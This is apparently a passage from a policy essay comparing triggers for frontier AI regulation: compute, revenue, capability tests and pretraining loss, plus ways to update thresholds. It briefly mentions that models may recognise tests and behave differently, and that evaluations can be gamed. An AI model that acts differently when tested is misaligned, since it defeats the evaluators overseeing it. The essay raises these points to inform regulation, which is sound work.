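| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train a model | The developer and whoever runs its chips | Distil a larger model, or rely on inference | Strong, efficient models fall below the line |
| Revenue or spending | Size of the company | Accountants and tax authorities | Put the model in a separate company | Misses small developers with dangerous models |
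| Capability test | What a model does in the test | Evaluators with access to the model | Test half-heartedly, or pick a lenient evaluator | Results are noisy, and models may recognise tests |
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts text | Anyone with the base model and the test text | Teach some skills only in later training | Ignores gains from post-training |

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, and small differences in wording change which companies a revenue threshold covers. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year on AI research and sold nothing would not count as a large developer in New York or Illinois, because it would have no revenue. It would also escape the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties, which require more than $50 million in revenue as well as at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers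 that have a model above 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, which would include this laboratory. The FRONTIER Act does count a company's affiliates together, which makes it harder to hide a model in a subsidiary.

Lawmakers have also tried to regulate cheap but powerful models. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators later removed that provision, and CSIS suggests they realised that a rule naming one technique would miss small models made with another. A bill in Michigan instead covers models that cost more than $5 million, if the developer also spent more than $100 million on compute for its models in the previous year. This would include a developer whose final training run was cheap because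 it followed many expensive experiments.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators fear, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and a government cannot test every model. Amodei would therefore use compute to decide which models to test. That is practical with about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP, but it would be much harder with 165 unless evaluators examined similar models as a group, as Caputo suggests. According to CSIS, the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that accompanies the AI Act, already lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model similar to one considered safe.

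A test also needs enough attempts to give a reliable result. Suppose a rule covers any model that completes a simulated cyberattack at least half the time. In ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% has a 15% chance of qualifying by luck, and a model with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of missing the threshold. With 100 attempts, the chance of wrongly covering the weaker model is almost zero, and the chance of missing the stronger one falls to about 2%.

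Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but if a high score brings obligations, they have a reason to want a low one. A developer could give its model poor tools or too little time, or look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one. This would not help if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

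A rule can also use a trigger that moves with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a 12-month threshold, though it notes that time-based definitions have problems of their own. A rule might cover any model that matches what the best model could do at some point in the past year. That threshold would never need updating, but a model could drop out of the rule because others had overtaken it, even if it remained just as useful to a criminal. Anthropic's framework also uses a moving trigger, under which a developer would have to publish a new safety document whenever it released a model materially more capable than its previous ones in any of the four risk areas, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards.

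### A shared limit on pretraining loss

When OpenAI published its loss data, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. He expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, the same range in which he predicts new abilities will appear.

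Loss has a clear advantage over training compute as a trigger because it falls both when a company uses more compute and when it finds a better pretraining method. More efficient pretraining therefore would not let a stronger model avoid the limit. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi thinks loss is much better than compute alone, though they are unsure it is the right measure.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's tokens average 3.5 bytes of text and its model has a loss of 0.80, while company B's tokens average 4.2 bytes and its model has a loss of 0.90. Dividing each loss by the natural logarithm of 2 and then by the average bytes per token gives bits per byte, which does not depend on how a company splits text.

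| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.330 |
| Company B | 0.90 | 4.2 | 0.309 |

Company B's model predicts the text better, but a limit of 0.85 per token would stop only company A. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests bits per byte for this reason, and adds that companies will need new test texts. Ord objects that a company can lower its loss on code by training on more of it, and measuring in bits per byte would not prevent this.

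A fixed limit on loss would also go out of date, because post-training keeps improving. Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index. If that continued for two years, a model at the limit would score about 14 points higher than one at the limit today. Under Naam's rule that task length doubles with every five points, it could handle tasks nearly seven times as long. A loss limit would therefore also need updates, along with a second measure that covers post-training.

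A company could avoid the limit by keeping some material out of pretraining and teaching it later, so that its base model looked weaker than its finished product. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between stages of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but says that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate. PYMNTS also notes that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date.

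Choosing the level may be the hardest part, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A rule could instead require safety checks after a set fall in loss within each company, where the figures are most comparable. At the rates Cotra and Denain estimated, a rule that made OpenAI stop for checks whenever its loss had fallen by 0.05 would have stopped it about every 27 months before February 2026 and about every four months since. The checks would become more frequent as progress sped up, without anyone having to revise the rule. They would still miss a jump that came entirely from post-training, like the one seen in the first reasoning models.

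### How to keep a rule up to date

Every trigger eventually needs correcting, and the most direct way for a legislature to arrange this is to let an agency change the rule. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to keep the Act's threshold in line with advancing technology. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have had the Commerce Department replace the order's threshold with its own definition. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it warned that the bill's threshold might miss some powerful models and asked that regulators be able to update such rules.

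California considered a slower arrangement and then dropped it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature, with a proposal, if he found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not have brought them under the law's main definition until legislators passed another law, which would have added a second lead time to the first. CSIS describes this process as much longer than the European one but more democratic.

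The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Raising them helps when growing budgets push too many models over the thresholds, but not when better methods allow dangerous models to stay below them. The bill tells officials to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, yet they would have to ask Congress if those advances made a lower threshold necessary. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that keeps widening its reach. A better compromise might let officials lower the threshold for a limited period, or only after a smaller model had failed a specified test.

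Review dates make somebody look at the rule even when nothing has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Anthropic's framework calls for a review at least once a year. How often reviews are needed depends on the pace of progress. If legislators can accept a threshold that is up to three times too high, they need a review every 19 months if efficiency doubles each year, every 12 months if it triples, and about every six months if it grows tenfold. With a two-year interval, the threshold could become nine times too high if efficiency triples each year and 100 times too high if it grows tenfold.

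Expiry clauses go further by ending a rule unless someone acts to keep it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes one in the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's transparency and audit duties, and its freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. That would stop an obsolete law from lingering, but it would also let a good law disappear through neglect, a real danger when Congress finds it hard to pass anything on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September the sponsors had split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor.

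Expiry suits emergency powers better, because circumstances can change within weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company used only internally. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90. To renew a final order, the secretary would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models that learned in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not evade the order by distillation.

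A rule can also be written in advance to take effect only when AI reaches a set threshold. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed this in August for AI systems that do AI research. The government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. Nothing would change before then, so people who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold have less reason to object. Most of the bills and laws that CSIS compared include a weaker version, in which developers define their own risk thresholds and explain how they assess their models against them.

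Such a commitment works only if someone can tell when the condition is met. To help with this, IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and research into ways to verify what companies do in their data centres. Pachocki's proposal needs a condition for lifting the limit as well as one for imposing it. His example is the development of a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Unless the companies agree on who decides whether such a successor works, each could declare the milestone met as soon as it wanted to train a bigger model.
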